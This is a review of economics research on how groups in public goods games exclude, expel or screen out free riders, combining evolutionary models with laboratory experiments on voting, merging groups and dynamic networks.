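With a multiplier of 3, expelling one free rider raises the remaining members' combined return on each contributed token by 0.60 in a group of five and by 0.15 in a group of 20. If the MPCR is fixed instead, they gain nothing, because the free rider's share does not reduce theirs. The next table uses contributions of 20 tokens.

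| Group size | Each contributor gains if *r* = 3 | Free rider loses if *r* = 3 | Each contributor gains if MPCR = 0.4 | Free rider loses if MPCR = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 12 | 48 | 0 | 32 |
| 20 | 3 | 57 | 0 | 152 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 58.5 | 0 | 312 |

With a fixed multiplier, excluding a free rider gives the contributors together exactly what the free rider loses, so the group's total earnings don't change. With a fixed MPCR, the free rider's loss benefits nobody, just as blocking one ship's view of a lighthouse would not help the other ships. Large groups with a fixed MPCR need very little assortment, only 0.04 in a group of 40, but their members have the least reason to exclude anybody.

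If one member gives a small amount *g* and the others give *ḡ* on average, expelling that member under a fixed multiplier gains each of the others *r*(*ḡ* − *g*)/*n* per round, so they profit from expelling anyone who gives less than their average. Under a fixed MPCR, each of them instead loses the MPCR times *g* in every later round, so they are better off keeping even a small contributor unless the expulsion changes how others behave.

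With a fixed multiplier, an excluder gains immediately, even in the last round of a game. Members therefore have more reason to pay to exclude a free rider than to punish one, but the difference shrinks as groups grow. Expelling a free rider from a group of 20 earns the contributors 57 tokens in total, or 3 each. If one member had to pay 5 tokens to do it, no one would profit from volunteering, although splitting the cost would take only about a quarter of a token from each contributor.

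### Can excluders spread?

Sasaki and Uchida modelled a large population that plays in random groups with a fixed multiplier. Contributors pay into the pot and free riders don't. Excluders pay into the pot and also spend γ to exclude each free rider in their group. An excluded free rider gets nothing.

A single excluder in a population of free riders does surprisingly well if exclusion always succeeds. The excluder removes the other *n* − 1 members, becomes the only person to share the pot, and earns *c*(*r* − 1) minus the cost of *n* − 1 exclusions. The free riders earn nothing. Excluders therefore spread from very low numbers if

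$$\gamma<\frac{c(r-1)}{n-1}$$

A lone punisher in the same position would only lose money. But the condition becomes stricter as groups grow, because the excluder has more people to remove and still earns only *c*(*r* − 1) from the pot. Sasaki and Uchida simulated groups of four and ten and found the same general pattern in both, but the limit on the cost was tighter in the larger groups.

A lone excluder gets back more than they contributed only if fewer than *r* people remain. With a multiplier of 3, the excluder has to remove at least three of the four free riders in a group of five, and at least 18 of the 19 in a group of 20. Excluders who can remove only one free rider per game therefore can't spread among free riders in groups of either size, as Sasaki and Uchida also found in their simulations.

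The reliability of exclusion matters for the same reason. The table shows what excluders need with a multiplier of 3 and contributions of 20 tokens. The second column assumes that exclusion always succeeds, and the other two assume that it costs nothing.

| Group size | Highest cost per free rider for a lone excluder | Success rate a lone excluder needs | Success rate needed once everyone excludes |
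| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 tokens | 41% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 4.4 tokens | 71% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 2.1 tokens | 86% | 1.8% |
| 40 | 1.0 token | 93% | 1.0% |

Exclusion is hard to start in a large group but easy to maintain. In a group of 20, a lone excluder has to succeed 86 percent of the time to make any profit. When the other 19 members are all excluders, a free rider earns less than they do if the chance that at least one of them catches the free rider is above 30 percent, so each excluder can fail nearly all the time.

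### Why contributors who don't exclude do little harm

Contributors who leave exclusion to others avoid its cost. Contributors can replace punishers because they likewise avoid the cost of punishing, but excluders are harder to replace.

An excluder's own effort makes a difference only if nobody else would have removed the free rider. If a share *z* of the population are excluders, this happens with probability (1 − *z*)<sup>*n*−2</sup> for each free rider in the group. When it does, the excluder gains *rc*/*n*, the same amount as in the example with one free rider. Excluders therefore earn more than other contributors if

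$$(1-z)^{\,n-2}\,\frac{rc}{n}>\gamma$$

Suppose the multiplier is 3 and each exclusion costs 0.6 tokens, or 3 percent of a 20-token contribution. In groups of five, excluders do better than other contributors as long as they make up less than 63 percent of the population. Above that share, contributors who leave exclusion to others do better, so the share of excluders falls again whenever free riders appear. The population stays safe because free riders can invade only if excluders fall below 4.5 percent. In groups of 20, the share of excluders settles at about 9 percent, and free riders can invade only if it falls below 1.8 percent. Fewer excluders are enough because each one protects 19 other people.

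An excluder earns less than a contributor in any group that contains a free rider. The excluder's overall advantage comes from the groups where nobody else excludes, which is how Simpson's paradox arises in this model.

Sasaki and Uchida found that exclusion can work when each attempt succeeds only half of the time, if excluding costs little. In groups of five with a multiplier of 3, excluders took over from any starting point when each exclusion cost 3 percent of a contribution. At 13 and 18 percent, they could persist once common but could not spread when rare. At 28 percent, contributors who did not exclude slowly replaced them, and free riders took over. Sasaki and Uchida also found that excluders who expelled contributors for failing to exclude usually lost out to ordinary excluders and contributors.

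These results depend on the multiplier staying the same when the group shrinks. With a fixed MPCR of 0.4, an excluder who removes everyone else gets back only 8 of the 20 tokens contributed and also pays for the exclusions, so excluders can't spread when they are rare. Even in a mixed group, they earn no more than other contributors, which makes them as vulnerable as punishers.

### Monitoring and repeated games

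The model also assumes that excluders can identify free riders at no cost. Sasaki and Uchida acknowledge that if monitoring is costly, contributors always do better than excluders and full cooperation is no longer stable. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) study costly monitoring in groups that play repeatedly in *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions*. Excluders pay a fixed monitoring cost σ whether or not there are free riders, expel all free riders in a given round *s*, and keep them out for the rest of the game.

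If the game lasts *T* rounds on average, a lone excluder among free riders loses *c*(1 − *r*/*n*) in each of the *s* − 1 rounds before the expulsion and earns *c*(*r* − 1) in every round from then on. The excluder comes out ahead if

$$(T-s+1)\,c(r-1)-(s-1)\,c\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)>\sigma+(n-1)\gamma$$

Liu and colleagues simulated ten-round games in groups of five, with a multiplier of 3. For a contribution of 20 tokens, monitoring would cost 2 tokens and each expulsion 8. Excluders can then replace free riders if they act by the eighth round. Their formula for this deadline gives the seventh round for groups of ten, the fifth for groups of 20 and the second for groups of 40. In groups of more than 50, expulsion is unprofitable even if it is immediate.

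Repetition still makes exclusion much more practical in large groups. One expulsion lasts for the rest of the game, so an excluder who acts at once in a ten-round game can pay about ten times as much per free rider as Sasaki and Uchida's limit allows. But the monitoring cost in the formula doesn't depend on group size, and watching 19 people is probably more work than watching four.

Early expulsion leads to a cycle in which excluders replace free riders, contributors who don't monitor replace excluders, and free riders then exploit the contributors. In large populations, contributors were still the most common type on average, and their share was highest when excluders acted in the first round. A population of 100 whose members occasionally changed strategy at random also had many contributors most of the time, along with enough excluders to keep free riders out. When expulsion came only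 in the ninth of ten rounds, free riders dominated.

### Excluders behind the front line

Excluders can survive much higher costs if they play only with their neighbours. In *Alliance formation with exclusion in the spatial public goods game* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2017), players sit on a grid and play in overlapping groups of five. Each player is a contributor, free rider, punisher or excluder. A single excluder keeps all the free riders in a group from sharing the pot.

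With a multiplier of 3.8, excluders who competed only with free riders won as long as removing four free riders cost less than 6.7 contributions. In a population without neighbourhoods, Sasaki and Uchida's limit would be 2.8 contributions. When ordinary contributors were also present, the limit rose from 6.7 to 9.4.

Contributors free ride on the excluders' work, but here they also help the excluders. A free rider next to an excluder imposes a huge cost on the excluder and can displace it. If a contributor stands between them, the contributor pays nothing for the exclusion, earns the full return because the excluder is in the group, and can displace the free rider. At a multiplier of 2, ordinary contributors died out early, and punishers took over this role. Punishers and excluders each lost to free riders without the other, but together they slowly eliminated the free riders.

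Such an alliance has to form a large enough cluster first. At a cost of about 6.15 contributions, excluders facing only free riders won about half of the simulations on a grid of 3,600 players and all of them on grids of more than 40,000. All the groups had five members, so it is unclear whether contributors could shield excluders in groups of 20, where each player would have many more free riders within reach.

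### Voting members out

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let laboratory groups vote to expel members. They put 128 Brown University students into groups of 16. Each player received 10 experimental dollars in each of 15 rounds, and the marginal per capita return (MPCR) was 0.2.

After every round but the last, players saw each other's contributions and could vote to remove any member. A player whom at least half of the members voted to remove moved permanently to a second group, where the endowment was only 5 dollars and there was no voting. Everyone who had voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 cents in the experimental currency.

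| | First round | Later rounds | Average number expelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No expulsion | 67% | 31% in round 3, under 20% in the last seven rounds | – |
| Expulsion, after a game without it | 83% | 98% in round 12 | 4.5 |
| Expulsion, first game | 87% | 90–94% until round 14 | 2.25 |
| Expulsion, second game | 95% | 100% in rounds 10 to 13 | 1.25 |

The percentages are average contributions as a share of the endowment, and those for games with expulsion cover only the players who remained. Contributions were also significantly higher with expulsion when the expelled players were included.

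In a group of 16 full contributors, each member earns 32 dollars per round. A free rider earns 40 dollars in one round, but after being expelled earns only about 5 dollars per round, because the second group never had enough members to make contributing profitable. Each round of exile therefore costs the free rider about 27 dollars, more than three times the 8 dollars gained by free riding.

It is harder to explain why people voted to expel others. The MPCR stayed at 0.2 as the group shrank, so removing even a complete free rider brought the voters no direct gain, and they had to pay for it. The expelled students had also usually contributed something, just over 6 dollars on average in the round before they left. If they had stayed and kept contributing that much, each remaining member would have earned an extra 1.20 dollars per round. Nobody would vote to expel anyone if everyone cared only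 about money and knew this about the others, so the threat would be empty. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that some people also care about punishing free riders.

Every expelled player was the lowest contributor in the group, or the next lowest and expelled along with the lowest. The more players contributed, the fewer votes they cast against low contributors. Votes also served as warnings, because players could see how many they had received. Those who received some votes, but not enough for expulsion, then gave more, especially if they had just seen someone else expelled.

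Contributions collapsed in the fifteenth round, when there was no vote. The drop was much sharper than in the experiment where Page and colleagues let players rank one another as partners, although many of those players also lost their reason to look good. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that fear of expulsion had replaced trust. But the same people started a second game with even higher contributions and expelled fewer members.

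*Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* describes an experiment in which players could vote people out only once, after the fifth of 15 rounds. In one version, they could also vote to punish the remaining members after the tenth round. This second threat raised contributions in the rounds before the punishment vote, even though the chance to expel had passed.

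### What expulsion wastes

One objection to expulsion is that it makes the group smaller. With a fixed multiplier, the remaining members lose nothing as long as the expelled person gave less than they did. With a fixed MPCR, they lose all of that person's future contributions, and the expelled player loses benefits they could have received at no cost to anyone. Expulsion then benefits the remaining members only if it makes them give enough more to offset their loss.

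The bigger the group, the less each remaining member has to add to make up for an expelled one. When a group of 16 loses somebody who gave 6 dollars, the other 15 have to give 0.40 more each. In a group of six, the other five would have to give 1.20 more each. If a group of 16 expels four people after the first round and the remaining 12 then contribute everything, those 12 earn 24 dollars each per round, and the average for all 16 is about 19. In a full group that contributes 20 percent, each player earns 14.40. In the experiment, average earnings including the expelled players were higher in each of the 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four without it. But if the threat had worked without any expulsions, everyone could have earned 32 dollars per round.

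Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, tested whether expulsion could also be profitable in a small group. In their experiment, 96 students in Bonn played in groups of six, with 10 tokens per round and an MPCR of 0.6. Everyone played ten rounds with voting and ten without, and half of the groups started with voting. Each player had one free vote per round and saw only the contributions of that round. Three votes were enough to expel a member from a group of five or six, and smaller groups needed fewer. Expelled players kept their 10 tokens in each remaining round but no longer received a share of the pot.

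Members who remained contributed more than 80 percent of their endowment after the first rounds. The average was still around 70 percent with expelled players counted as contributing nothing, whereas contributions fell sharply in the games without voting. In the published version, Maier-Rigaud and colleagues (2010) report that ostracism significantly raised contributions in all but the first and last rounds, and that average earnings were higher despite the smaller groups.

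Players expelled a third of all participants, however, with 16 people removed in the first two rounds, nine in the next six and eight in the last two. If two members of a group of six leave and the other four contribute 80 percent, those four earn 21.2 tokens each per round and the two who left earn 10. The average for all six is about the same as in a full group that contributes only 29 percent. Expulsion raised earnings because contributions fell so low without it.

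The expulsions in the last round could not affect anyone's later behaviour or earnings. Like the paid votes at Brown, they are evidence that people also expel free riders because they object to free-riding.

The two experiments had similar multipliers when all members were present, 3.2 in the groups of 16 and 3.6 in the groups of six. Contributors in the larger groups lost 80 percent of what they gave, compared with 40 percent in the smaller groups, but they contributed a larger share of their endowment. So a group of 16 with a low return per head can discipline its members by voting to expel them. The comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because players at Brown also saw one another's past contributions, paid for successful votes and earned less if expelled.

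Groups can avoid the waste by excluding free riders from something other than the pot they contribute to. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues describe an experiment by David Masclet in which each period had a production phase followed by a social activity. After production, a single vote was enough to bar a player from that period's social activity. Contributions to production rose, whether or not voting had a cost, and the excluded players kept producing. Groups can also let expelled players earn their way back, as in an experiment by Gary Charness and Chun-Lei Yang that also allowed groups to merge.

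Groups may also differ in whether they want the power to exclude members. Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger (2019), in *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment*, let players vote on whether to introduce it. Those who voted in favor contributed more than those who voted against, but only when the group adopted the rule. Players who vote for exclusion may be willing to contribute but hold back when nothing protects them from free riders.

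### Who may come in

Expulsion removes a free rider only after they have taken a share. A group that controls entry can avoid this and can also limit its size. Limiting size matters for goods that become crowded, where the return per head falls as members join, but slowly enough that the multiplier still rises.

In a hypothetical group, the MPCR is 0.8 minus 0.05 for each member, and everyone contributes 20 tokens. The next table shows what each existing member earns before and after one more person joins.

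| Current members | Each earns now | After a contributor joins | After a free rider joins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48 | 55 | 44 |
| 8 | 64 | 63 | 56 |
| 12 | 48 | 39 | 36 |

Members of a group of four gain by admitting more contributors until the group reaches its best size of eight. Outsiders who would otherwise keep their 20 tokens gain by joining even a group of 12, so with free entry the group grows well past eight, even if nobody free rides. Free riders hurt the members whatever the group's size.

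In *Endogenous Group Formation*, Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2008) compared three rules for changing groups in a public goods experiment: free entry and exit, restricted entry with free exit, and free entry with restricted exit. The rules significantly affected how individuals behaved and how well groups did.

In a second set of experiments, with a good subject to crowding, *Coming and going* (Ahn, Isaac and Salmon, 2009) found that restricted entry raised average earnings for some players compared with the other two rules. Members contributed more under restricted entry than in groups of the same size under the other rules. Restricted entry also kept groups from growing too far beyond the best size, so they suffered less from crowding than other groups with the same average contribution. These results fit the simulations by Nakamaru and Yokoyama, where cooperation evolved only if groups could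 turn candidates away.

Contributors seem to want control over who is in their group even when free riders don't reduce their earnings. Guido and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Andrea Robbett in which players could move freely among six locations, and some valued the public good more than others. Those who valued it highly were generally the first to move into empty locations and contributed a lot. The others arrived later and contributed less, and the high contributors then moved on. Moving was a sensible way to protect their earnings when the good could become crowded. But high contributors also left when extra members took nothing from anyone, and crowding explained only about half of their movement. A dislike of free riders may therefore lead people to exclude others from large groups with a fixed MPCR, where the payoffs give them no reason to do so and each exclusion reduces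 total earnings the most.

### A price of admission

A group can also keep free riders out without voting on anyone, by making membership costly. A plain entry fee can't do this if people care only about money. In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, joining three contributors is worth 12 tokens to another contributor and 24 to a free rider, so any fee high enough to deter the free rider also deters the contributor. In larger groups with the same multiplier, joining is still worth 12 tokens to a contributor but up to 32 to a free rider.

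A price for joining a group can keep free riders out if contributors mind paying it less than free riders do. Guido and colleagues review an experiment by Brekke and colleagues in which players chose between two kinds of three-person groups. Members of blue groups received an extra payment, while in red groups the same sum went to the Red Cross. People who had contributed more in an earlier one-shot game tended to choose red, and contributions stayed high in red groups but declined in blue groups. In a version where the red groups received no extra money, few players, if any, chose red, and cooperation broke down.

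Aimone and colleagues let players offer to give up part of the return on the money they kept for themselves, and the computer grouped those who offered the most. A token kept was then worth as little as 0.55 instead of 1. The loss falls on free riders, because at that rate a player who keeps all 20 tokens loses the value of 9 tokens, while one who contributes everything loses nothing. The more cooperative players gave up more of their private return and ended up together, and their groups provided more of the public good than randomly formed ones.

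## Experiments with large or growing groups

The experiments with groups of 40 or 100 gave players no control over who was in their group, and most experiments on partner choice used groups of two to six. Wu and colleagues combined partner choice with larger groups in their second study, where groups had 4, 20 or 40 members and people decided once. Experiments in which players choose repeatedly have used smaller groups, or networks of partners instead of a shared pot.

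### One decision in groups of up to 40

The 1,132 Americans in the study each had 20 tokens and could contribute all or none. The multiplier was 1.6 at every group size, so contributing cost a player more in larger groups. In the control condition, nobody learned who had contributed. In the partner-choice condition, players knew beforehand that some or all of the others would see their decision and that each member would then pick a partner for a new task. Anyone who wasn't picked would miss that task. In the punishment condition, members could pay 1 token to take 3 tokens from somebody else, up to ten times.

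Partner choice multiplied the odds of contributing by 2.28, and punishment multiplied them by 1.70. Neither effect varied significantly with group size. The table shows the share of players who contributed. Most of these figures are calculated from the published regression, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| | 4 players | 20 players | 40 players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 66% | 63% | 66% |
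| Partner choice | 85% | 75% | 83% |
| Punishment | 84% | 71% | 73% |

Partner choice added between 12 and 19 points at every group size. Punishment added 18 points in groups of four but only 7 or 8 in the larger groups. That decline could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out sizeable differences between group sizes. For partner choice, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on the odds in groups of 40 runs from about a third of the effect in groups of four to twice that effect.

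The design also kept constant most of what theorists expect to change with group size. Every member picked one partner, so the average player received one pick whether the group had four members or 40, and competition to be chosen did not increase. Players in a group of 40 also did not have to keep track of 39 people, because they stated whom they would pick for each possible mix of contributors and free riders among three other members.

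The reward for being picked could exceed the cost of contributing at every group size. In the new task, each player received six tokens and could hand them to the chosen partner, who got 18. If 80 percent of players contribute, and everyone picks a contributor and hands over their tokens, each contributor receives 22.5 tokens on average, more than the 19.2 that contributing costs in a group of 40. If only two thirds of the players hand over their tokens, contributors receive 15 on average, which covers the cost of 12 in a group of four but not the higher cost in a group of 20 or 40.

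Players chose partners only for the two-person task. Contributors still shared the pot with the same free riders, so partner choice created no assortment in the public goods game. The study is therefore evidence that people contribute more to a large group when this can win them a partner elsewhere. It doesn't test whether a large group can keep free riders out. The partner-choice condition also differed from the control both in making players' decisions visible and in letting others choose them as partners. Wu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that visibility alone may not raise cooperation.

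Contributions were high even in the control condition, where two thirds of the anonymous players gave their entire endowment. Players in earlier experiments gave 37.7 percent on average. As in their first study, Wu and colleagues suspect that selective dropout inflated the figures. Everyone decided only once, so the study can't show whether contributions would have declined over time. In longer games, partner choice has its largest effect on that decline.

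### Groups that grow by merging

In Charness and Yang (2008), *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision*, players repeatedly decided who would share their pot. The experiment put people into societies of nine, which started as three groups of three. Each player had 25 tokens per round. After every three rounds, players saw the average contribution of each member of their own group over those rounds, and the overall average of each other group. They could then change the groups in three steps:

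1. Any member could leave without anyone's consent.
2. The remaining members voted on one another, and a majority of the voters could expel someone.
3. Groups and single players could merge if at least 60 percent of the members on each side agreed.

The computer considered the largest groups first and put any players left over into groups of their own. Expelled players could join another group at once or return to their old one later. A game lasted 15 rounds with four opportunities to regroup, and most players then played a second game in a new society with new identification numbers.

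The multiplier rose by 10 percent with each additional member in one version and stopped rising at four members in the other. The table also gives the assortment that contributors would need if groups of that size formed without further choice.

| Group size | Multiplier, growing | MPCR | Required *a* | Multiplier, capped | MPCR | Required *a* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | – |
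| 2 | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 1.46 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.76 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 1.60 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 1.94 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 1.60 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 2.13 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.60 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 2.34 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 2.58 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.60 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The growing version lies between a fixed multiplier and a fixed MPCR. Members of a larger group get less back from their own tokens but earn more if everyone contributes. Each member then earns 64 tokens in a group of nine and 36 in a group of three. In the capped version, nobody gains from the group growing beyond four.

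Contributions averaged 90.9 percent of the endowment when the multiplier kept growing and 83.9 percent when it stopped growing. These averages exclude players without a group and the three rounds after each game's last vote. A third set of players stayed in fixed groups of three, six or nine with the growing multipliers, and their contributions fell to about 25 percent by the end.

Fixed groups and groups formed by choice differed most at the largest sizes. Excluding the last three rounds of each game, fixed groups of nine contributed 22 percent, while groups of nine formed by choice contributed 99.6 percent under the same payoff rules. Part of this gap is due to selection, because only groups whose members already contributed could grow to nine.

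### Why some groups kept growing

The next table compares the two versions. The rows on leaving and expulsion cover groups of four or more that still faced another vote.

| | Growing multiplier | Capped multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Players | 63 | 54 |
| Regroupings that produced a group of five or more | 54 of 56 | 17 of 48 |
| Mergers between groups | 23 | 11 |
| Larger groups that survived the next vote intact | 32 of 41 | 15 of 35 |
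| Members who left | 2 | 12 |
| Members whom the group expelled | 7 | 20 |

With a growing multiplier, the whole society joined a single group after 3 of the 28 regroupings in the first game and 10 of the 28 in the second. Six of the seven societies had a group of at least seven by the end of each game. Most mergers took place at the first opportunity, especially in the second game, when players already knew what a large group was worth. With the cap, societies most often split into groups of four, three and two. Groups of six or more formed six times before the last vote, but none survived the next vote.

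Payoffs explain much of this difference. If eight members of a group of nine contribute everything and the ninth gives nothing, the eight earn 57.3 tokens each per round with a growing multiplier. Expelling the ninth raises this only to 58.6, because the smaller group has a lower multiplier, so the eight do better by keeping anyone who gives more than about 4.6 of their 25 tokens. With the cap, the eight earn 35.6 tokens each with the free rider and 40 without, and they gain from expelling anyone who gives less than the full amount. The capped groups therefore had a reason to quarrel over small shortfalls that the growing groups could tolerate.

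Free riders also had more to lose in a large group that kept growing. A free rider among eight full contributors gains about 18 tokens per round until the next vote. If the others expel them and nobody else takes them in, they earn 25 tokens per round instead of 64. In a capped group of four, a free rider gains 15 tokens per round before expulsion and loses 15 per round while alone, so the gains from three rounds of free-riding offset the losses from three rounds alone.

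Players' votes broadly followed these incentives. They were more likely to leave when they had given more than the rest of their group and when another group had a high average contribution. They expelled only people who had given less than the group's average, and merged more readily with groups that contributed a lot. But they preferred to merge with larger groups even in the capped version, where size alone brought no gain.

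Leaving a group also made a player's record public. Outsiders saw only a group's average, so a contributor stuck with two free riders looked as bad as they did. After leaving, the contributor could show a high average and join a better group. Group averages could also hide free riders when two groups merged, but the new group saw everyone's contributions after three rounds and could expel the free riders.

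Groups could still vote to remove people even when all nine players had joined. Since no outsiders were left, contributions must have stayed so high because of the threat of expulsion rather than assortment. Ehrhart and Keser's earlier experiment had similar economies of scale but no way to exclude anyone, and according to Charness and Yang, its players contributed only 52 percent overall.

### After the last vote

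Contributions fell sharply after the last vote. In the first game, the share of players who gave nothing rose from 3 percent in the first round after that vote to 11 percent in the second and 21 percent in the third. In the second game, the shares were 20, 27 and 46 percent. Charness and Yang think that some free riders had been posing as cooperators and stopped when they realised they no longer faced any consequences. Others then followed, and conditional cooperators withdrew their cooperation as they saw contributions fall.

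If everyone cared only about money and knew this about the others, cooperation should have unravelled from the end of the game. Nobody would contribute after the last vote, so group membership would then be worth nothing and players would have no reason to fear that vote. Charness and Yang calculate that a self-interested member of a nine-person group with a growing multiplier should still contribute until the last vote if they expect the others to give at least 31 percent of their tokens afterwards. The figure is 50 percent in a group of four and 57 percent in a group of nine with a capped multiplier. Larger groups are therefore less prone to unravelling only if they are also more productive.

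Even with the collapse, players with a growing multiplier earned much more in the last three rounds of the second game than in the opening rounds, when they were in groups of three. Three-person groups would have had to contribute 97 percent of their tokens to earn as much.

### Free riders who came back

Charness and Yang classify 39 of the 117 players in the two versions with free choice as reformed, meaning that they gave less than 15 tokens on average at the start of the first game and at least 21.3 late in the second. Permanent expulsion might have shut many of them out. Groups judged candidates by the latest three rounds only, so a former free rider who had contributed for three rounds looked as good as someone who had always contributed.

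The experiment can't show that readmission caused the change, because no group played under the same rules with permanent expulsion. People also learn from one game to the next, as they did in the expulsion experiment at Brown University.

The comparison with fixed groups has a similar weakness. Players in fixed groups learned nothing about what individual members had given, while the others saw individual averages every three rounds. The gap could reflect this information as well as the power to choose. Charness and Yang cite a 2001 experiment by Rachel Croson in which average contributions did not depend on whether players saw individual contributions, and they consider the gap too large for information to explain. Their argument is reasonable for fixed groups, but information may matter more when players can act on it.

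In the published version, *Starting small toward voluntary formation of efficient large groups in public goods* (2014), Charness and Yang attribute the high contributions to economies of scale and players' knowledge that bad behavior leads to exclusion or refusal of entry. Both seem necessary for large groups. Players in the capped version also knew that bad behavior led to exclusion, and they contributed nearly as much but stayed in small groups.

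Mergers have also produced large groups in weak-link games, where the lowest effort in a group determines what everyone earns. Members gain nothing by doing less than the others, but they lose if one person does less. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave or merge groups and made larger groups more productive. Large, efficient groups formed in most communities. Expulsion was not needed, perhaps because nobody can gain by exploiting the others in such a game.

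### Choosing neighbours one at a time

Experiments on networks have involved more people than Charness and Yang's societies and have given players even more freedom to choose their partners. Each player is linked to some of the others and chooses one action towards all of these neighbours in each round. Between rounds, players can change some of their links.

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, ran such games with about 20 people in each. A contributor paid 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, and a free rider paid nothing. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, describe how the links changed. After each round, the computer picked some pairs at random, told one person in each pair what the other had just done, and let that person make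 or break the link without the other's consent.

Cooperation declined over time when the links were fixed, when the computer reshuffled them every round, and when players could update 10 percent of pairs per round. It stayed high when they could update 30 percent. In a game of 20 people, each player makes about one decision per round at the 10 percent rate and about three at the 30 percent rate. Players tended to cut links with free riders and form links with contributors, so contributors gained more cooperative neighbours. Jordan and colleagues suspect that people in fast-changing networks also cooperate to attract new partners, even when their current neighbours do not cooperate.

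Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, found that much slower change was enough to raise cooperation. In their 12-round games, 24 people each started with five neighbours and could choose whom to link with. A new link required the consent of both sides, but either side could cut one. When players could change links after every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80 and 100 percent for most of the game, then fell in the last rounds to the level of fixed networks. Even one change every three rounds raised cooperation significantly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the freedom to choose particular people, which the earlier design did not allow. However, their 94 games involved only 108 different people, some of whom played many times.

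Players rarely cut their links with free riders. A contributor earned 4 points from a contributing neighbour and lost 1 to a free-riding one, so a player who could change only one link gained more by adding a contributor than by dropping a free rider. Cuts made up only 10 percent of all changes, and contributors accepted about 40 percent of the links that free riders proposed. When players could change three or five links per round, nearly everyone was linked to everyone else by the fourth round. Contributors who later met a few free riders started to free ride instead of cutting them off, although they had almost no other use for their changes.

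Wang and colleagues then raised the losses from free-riding. A contributor now lost 5 points to a free-riding neighbour, and two free riders lost 1 point each instead of gaining 1. Cutting ties with a free rider was now worth more than adding a contributor. Cuts rose to 22 percent of partner changes, and in seven of nine games cooperation exceeded 90 percent in nine of the 12 rounds. Contributors could already cut ties with free riders, and the higher losses gave them a reason to do so, though such losses could instead have frightened them into free-riding.

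### How a network differs from a pot

A player in these networks can drop a free rider without affecting anyone else. In Wang and colleagues' first set of games, a free rider lost 7 points per round when a contributor cut their link, and the contributor's other links stayed the same. In a public goods group of 20, however, a member who wants to stop a free rider from sharing the pot has to persuade the others to vote for expulsion or leave the whole group.

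The effect of adding partners on incentives also depends on the game. In Rand and colleagues' game, a contributor with *k* neighbours pays 50*k* points and produces 100*k*, so the benefit is always twice the cost. If contributors and free riders have the same number of neighbours, contributors earn more when assortment exceeds 0.5, whether they have four neighbours or 19. In a shared-pot game, the required assortment changes with group size.

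As with a common pot, players in a network choose a single action for all their neighbours, so they can treat neighbours differently only by changing which neighbours they have. A near-complete network of 24 players is therefore something like a group of 24, except that each member can cut their own link to any other.

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had 24 people play a public goods game with their neighbours on fixed networks, which ranged from separate clusters to random links. The shape of the network had no significant effect on average contributions.

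*Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* reports an experiment with 2,675 people that varied whether players could change their links and whether they knew everyone's past. Players used reputations to choose partners, but the level of cooperation depended only on whether they could change their links. This fits the earlier observation that leaving a bad partner requires little information. The result may not apply to joining a large group, where members can judge a newcomer only by their record.

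Results differ on how fast links should change. Wang and colleagues found that each increase in the number of changes allowed helped less than the one before, and that 23 changes per round were no better than five. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (2013), which studied 1,529 people in 90 networks, found that an intermediate rate was best. When links changed too slowly, people kept many links, even to free riders.

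### The largest groups in which members could choose

In these experiments, the largest group that shared a pot and could make repeated choices had 16 players, at Brown University. Groups there started at full size and could change size only by expelling people. The largest group that players built up themselves had nine members, in Charness and Yang's experiment. Wu and colleagues used groups of 40, but their members decided once and chose partners for a different task.

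The experiments with groups of 16 and nine can't settle whether partner choice would work in groups of 20 or 40. Both gave members an unusually strong reason to stay, since a group with many contributors paid far more than the alternative. The group of 16 had a fixed marginal per capita return, so it was most productive at full size, and Charness and Yang's groups grew large only when size made them more productive. With a fixed multiplier, as in Wu and colleagues' study, members gain nothing by building a large group. Collective decisions also get harder as groups grow. Detemple and Kosfeld found that groups were about 45 percent more likely to fail to set up a sanctioning institution as they grew, and attributed this to the voting rule and the reluctance of people who had stayed out to change their minds.

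Repeated choice also requires far more people at once than a one-shot game. Wu and colleagues could collect decisions separately and form the groups afterwards, which is impossible when players respond to one another. Page and colleagues used pools four times the size of their groups. At that ratio, groups of 40 would need 160 people playing simultaneously.
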